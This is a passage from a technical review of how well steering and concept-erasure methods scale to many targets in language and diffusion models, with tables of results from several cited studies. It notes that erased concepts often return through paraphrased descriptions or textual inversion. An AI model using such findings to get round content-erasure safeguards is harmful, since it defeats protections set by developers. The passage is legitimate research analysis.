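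These differences are only rough estimates of interaction, because the figures average over many attributes and the researchers retrained the gates for each combination. Constant steering at every layer is also harsher than the usual single-layer method.

The scores for control are less favourable to gating as a complete explanation. Across nine models, Gurgurov and colleagues combined each of nine languages with each of 14 behavioural directions, such as funny or serious. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of success on both attributes and, where needed, relevance:

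| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

K-Steering and ORBIT also adapt to the current activation, yet they did no better than constant strength. Replacing constant strengths with separately trained gates added 15 points, and training the gates together added 18, so joint training seems to matter about as much as gating. A gate trained alone has never received activations that another vector has shifted, so it may choose the wrong strength. Joint training would be hard to extend to a long blocklist if every combination needed its own training run.

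### Other differences between the experiments

Names are narrower targets than most behaviours. "Tom Cruise" is relevant to very few prompts, while honesty or tone is relevant to almost every sentence, so even a perfect gate for tone might be open much of the time. This partly overlaps with the previous explanation, since acting only on matching inputs helps most when matches are rare. Gates can still help with broad behaviours by skipping tokens that need no correction. *GAPS*, for example, includes a gate that changes a coordinate of the activation only if its current value fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one.

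The tests also differ in difficulty. A test of five behaviours requires all five in the same answer, whereas each prompt in a test of 100 erased celebrities usually names only one, so the other 99 erasures should be nearly inactive. A prompt containing five erased concepts would be a fairer comparison, but few studies test this. Suppressing many things at once is also easier than expressing them. A picture can leave out 100 people, but a summary can't easily be formal, full of slang and written in rhyme.

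Developers of erasure methods also do more to prevent interference, for example by supplying a retain set and adjusting the settings as the list grows. Steering baselines usually get less tuning. The one in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* adds every vector at layer 10 with a multiplier of 3, chosen from tests of single behaviours. Better tuning would probably narrow the gap, but a steered language model would still have to show several traits in one answer.

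Overlap between directions is a weaker explanation. Kang and colleagues found that steering vectors combined less reliably as their cosine similarity rose. But celebrity names probably have more in common than an output language and a tendency to refuse, and the lists of celebrities are much longer. Overlap can explain why some combinations work better than others within each field, but if it also explained the gap between the fields, image models should tolerate shorter lists than language models.

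Image models may also tolerate long lists because many erasures are shallow. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods with descriptions that avoided the erased concept's name. Most methods did noticeably worse on these than on direct prompts. In one example, a model with "dog" erased generated a dog when the prompt described a loyal companion with a wagging tail.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found that removing concepts more thoroughly had worse side effects. They erased ten objects and three art styles, then used textual inversion to search for an input embedding that brings a concept back. The methods they tested include UCE and ESD-x, which edit or retrain cross-attention, and two that remove concepts more thoroughly. One of these two, STEREO, searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against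 them.

| Method | Erased concept recognised, ordinary prompt | Erased concept recognised, textual inversion | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

All four methods look successful with ordinary prompts, but the two thorough ones preserved unrelated concepts much less well. If erasure required that a concept never appear, however the user asked for it, the lists image models tolerate would probably be much shorter. Suppressing a behaviour in a language model is closer to this stricter standard, because there is usually no single name that triggers the behaviour.

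### Sparse autoencoders as a check

Sparse autoencoders allow something close to gated steering in image models. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) attaches one to a cross-attention block without changing the model's weights. At each denoising step, it multiplies the target concept's features by a negative number in regions of the image where they are more active than average, and leaves them unchanged elsewhere.

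Their main test used a model specially trained on 50 styles and 20 objects. Cassano and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare SAeUron with SAEmnesia, their one-feature-per-concept method. In the table, retention is the average of accuracy on other concepts of the same kind and on concepts of the other kind:

| Method | Removed together | Targets not recognised | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
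| SAeUron | 1 style | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| SAeUron | 49 styles | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| SAeUron | 1 object | 87.2% | 79.9% |
| SAeUron | 9 objects | 64.0% | 48.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 1 object | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 9 objects | 92.4% | 60.9% |

SAeUron's retention fell by 3.5 points when it removed 48 more styles, but by over 31 points when it removed eight more objects. The type of concept mattered far more than the length of the list. One reason may be that styles needed a gentler intervention. Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −1 and one feature at each step for every style, but multipliers as large as −30 for some objects. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects also interfere with one another, and SAEmnesia's training penalises correlations between objects and styles but not among objects.

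The result for 49 styles has limited generality because only one style was left to preserve in each run, and the autoencoder had seen all 50 in training. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half the styles, it removed 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the others. Adding unforeseen concepts to a blocklist could therefore require new training. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* also describes assigning one feature to each concept as restrictive when a concept's meaning is spread over several features. Cassano and colleagues expect difficulties with 20,000 or more concepts, and suggest that retraining on filtered data may eventually be more practical.

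*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) moved the intervention to the text encoder and added a stricter gate. The method, ItD, selects features that the target concepts activate but a list of normal concepts does not. It then uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error to decide whether the text refers to a target. If it does not, ItD leaves the original embedding unchanged.

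After ItD erased 50 celebrities, a detector recognised none of them. It still recognised 89.1% of 100 other celebrities, about the same as before the edit. On 10,000 real user prompts that the autoencoder hadn't seen in training, the FID was 0.91, compared with 4.18 for CPE and 11.10 for MACE. These results are good evidence that a more selective gate reduces leakage, although the autoencoder's training data included the names of both the erased and retained celebrities.

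But a good gate doesn't make the intervention itself harmless. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines pictures from which SAeUron or SAEmnesia had removed a single object. An automatic judge found visual artefacts in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 50% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% without erasure. The steered activations were sometimes about ten times as long as normal ones, much like those in an over-steered language model.

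They then used the autoencoder only to detect the target. Wherever it did, they replaced the activation with one from another part of the same picture. Artefacts fell to about 16% for both methods. Retention of styles rose from 74% to 87% with SAeUron and from 88% to 98% with SAEmnesia, though erasure was slightly weaker. Much of the damage therefore came from the size and direction of the steering, even though the autoencoder had detected the right regions.

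### How the measurements mislead

A low CLIP score on erased concepts can mean that the whole model is ruined. When Tian and colleagues erased 50 celebrities with AdvUnlearn, the score on those celebrities was 16.7, which looks better than ItD's 19.7. But the score on retained celebrities also fell, from 34.9 to 17.6, and the detector recognised only 2.8% of them.

Recognition tests have a similar weakness, because a badly distorted picture counts as a successful erasure if the classifier no longer detects the target. SAEmnesia scored 94.7% on this measure. Human raters saw artefacts in 90.7% of a sample of its pictures, while the automatic judge flagged only 39.5%.

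FID on everyday captions can miss severe damage elsewhere. When Tian and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 artistic styles, recognition of 100 celebrities fell from 89.1% to 10.8%, while COCO FID improved from 14.7 to 12.7. The retain set for that task presumably contained artists but no celebrities. Wei and colleagues found that most methods kept a comparable or better FID, although most preserved concepts similar to the target less well than random concepts. Image models may therefore tolerate long lists less well than the usual scores suggest.

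For steered text, an average trait score can hide that one trait dominates. An answer that scores 90 on one trait and 10 on another has the same average as an answer that scores 50 on both, but it hardly shows the second trait. The harmonic mean would be 18 for the first answer and 50 for the second.

High fluency may mean only that the steering is too weak, as with MAT-STEER in Ghasemi and colleagues' tests. Gurgurov and colleagues had to add a training penalty to stop their gates from settling at very low strengths or staying closed. A gate that never opened would preserve all the model's knowledge because it would have no effect on the model. Erasure has the same problem. On the longest lists, SAFREE had excellent retention but erased almost nothing.

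Few studies measure single and joint interventions with the same metric, so interaction terms can rarely be calculated. A benchmark can also cover many concepts without testing their joint removal. *EMMA* covers 206 concepts but measures the effects of removing one at a time, so good results on all of them wouldn't show that a model could withstand 206 erasures together.
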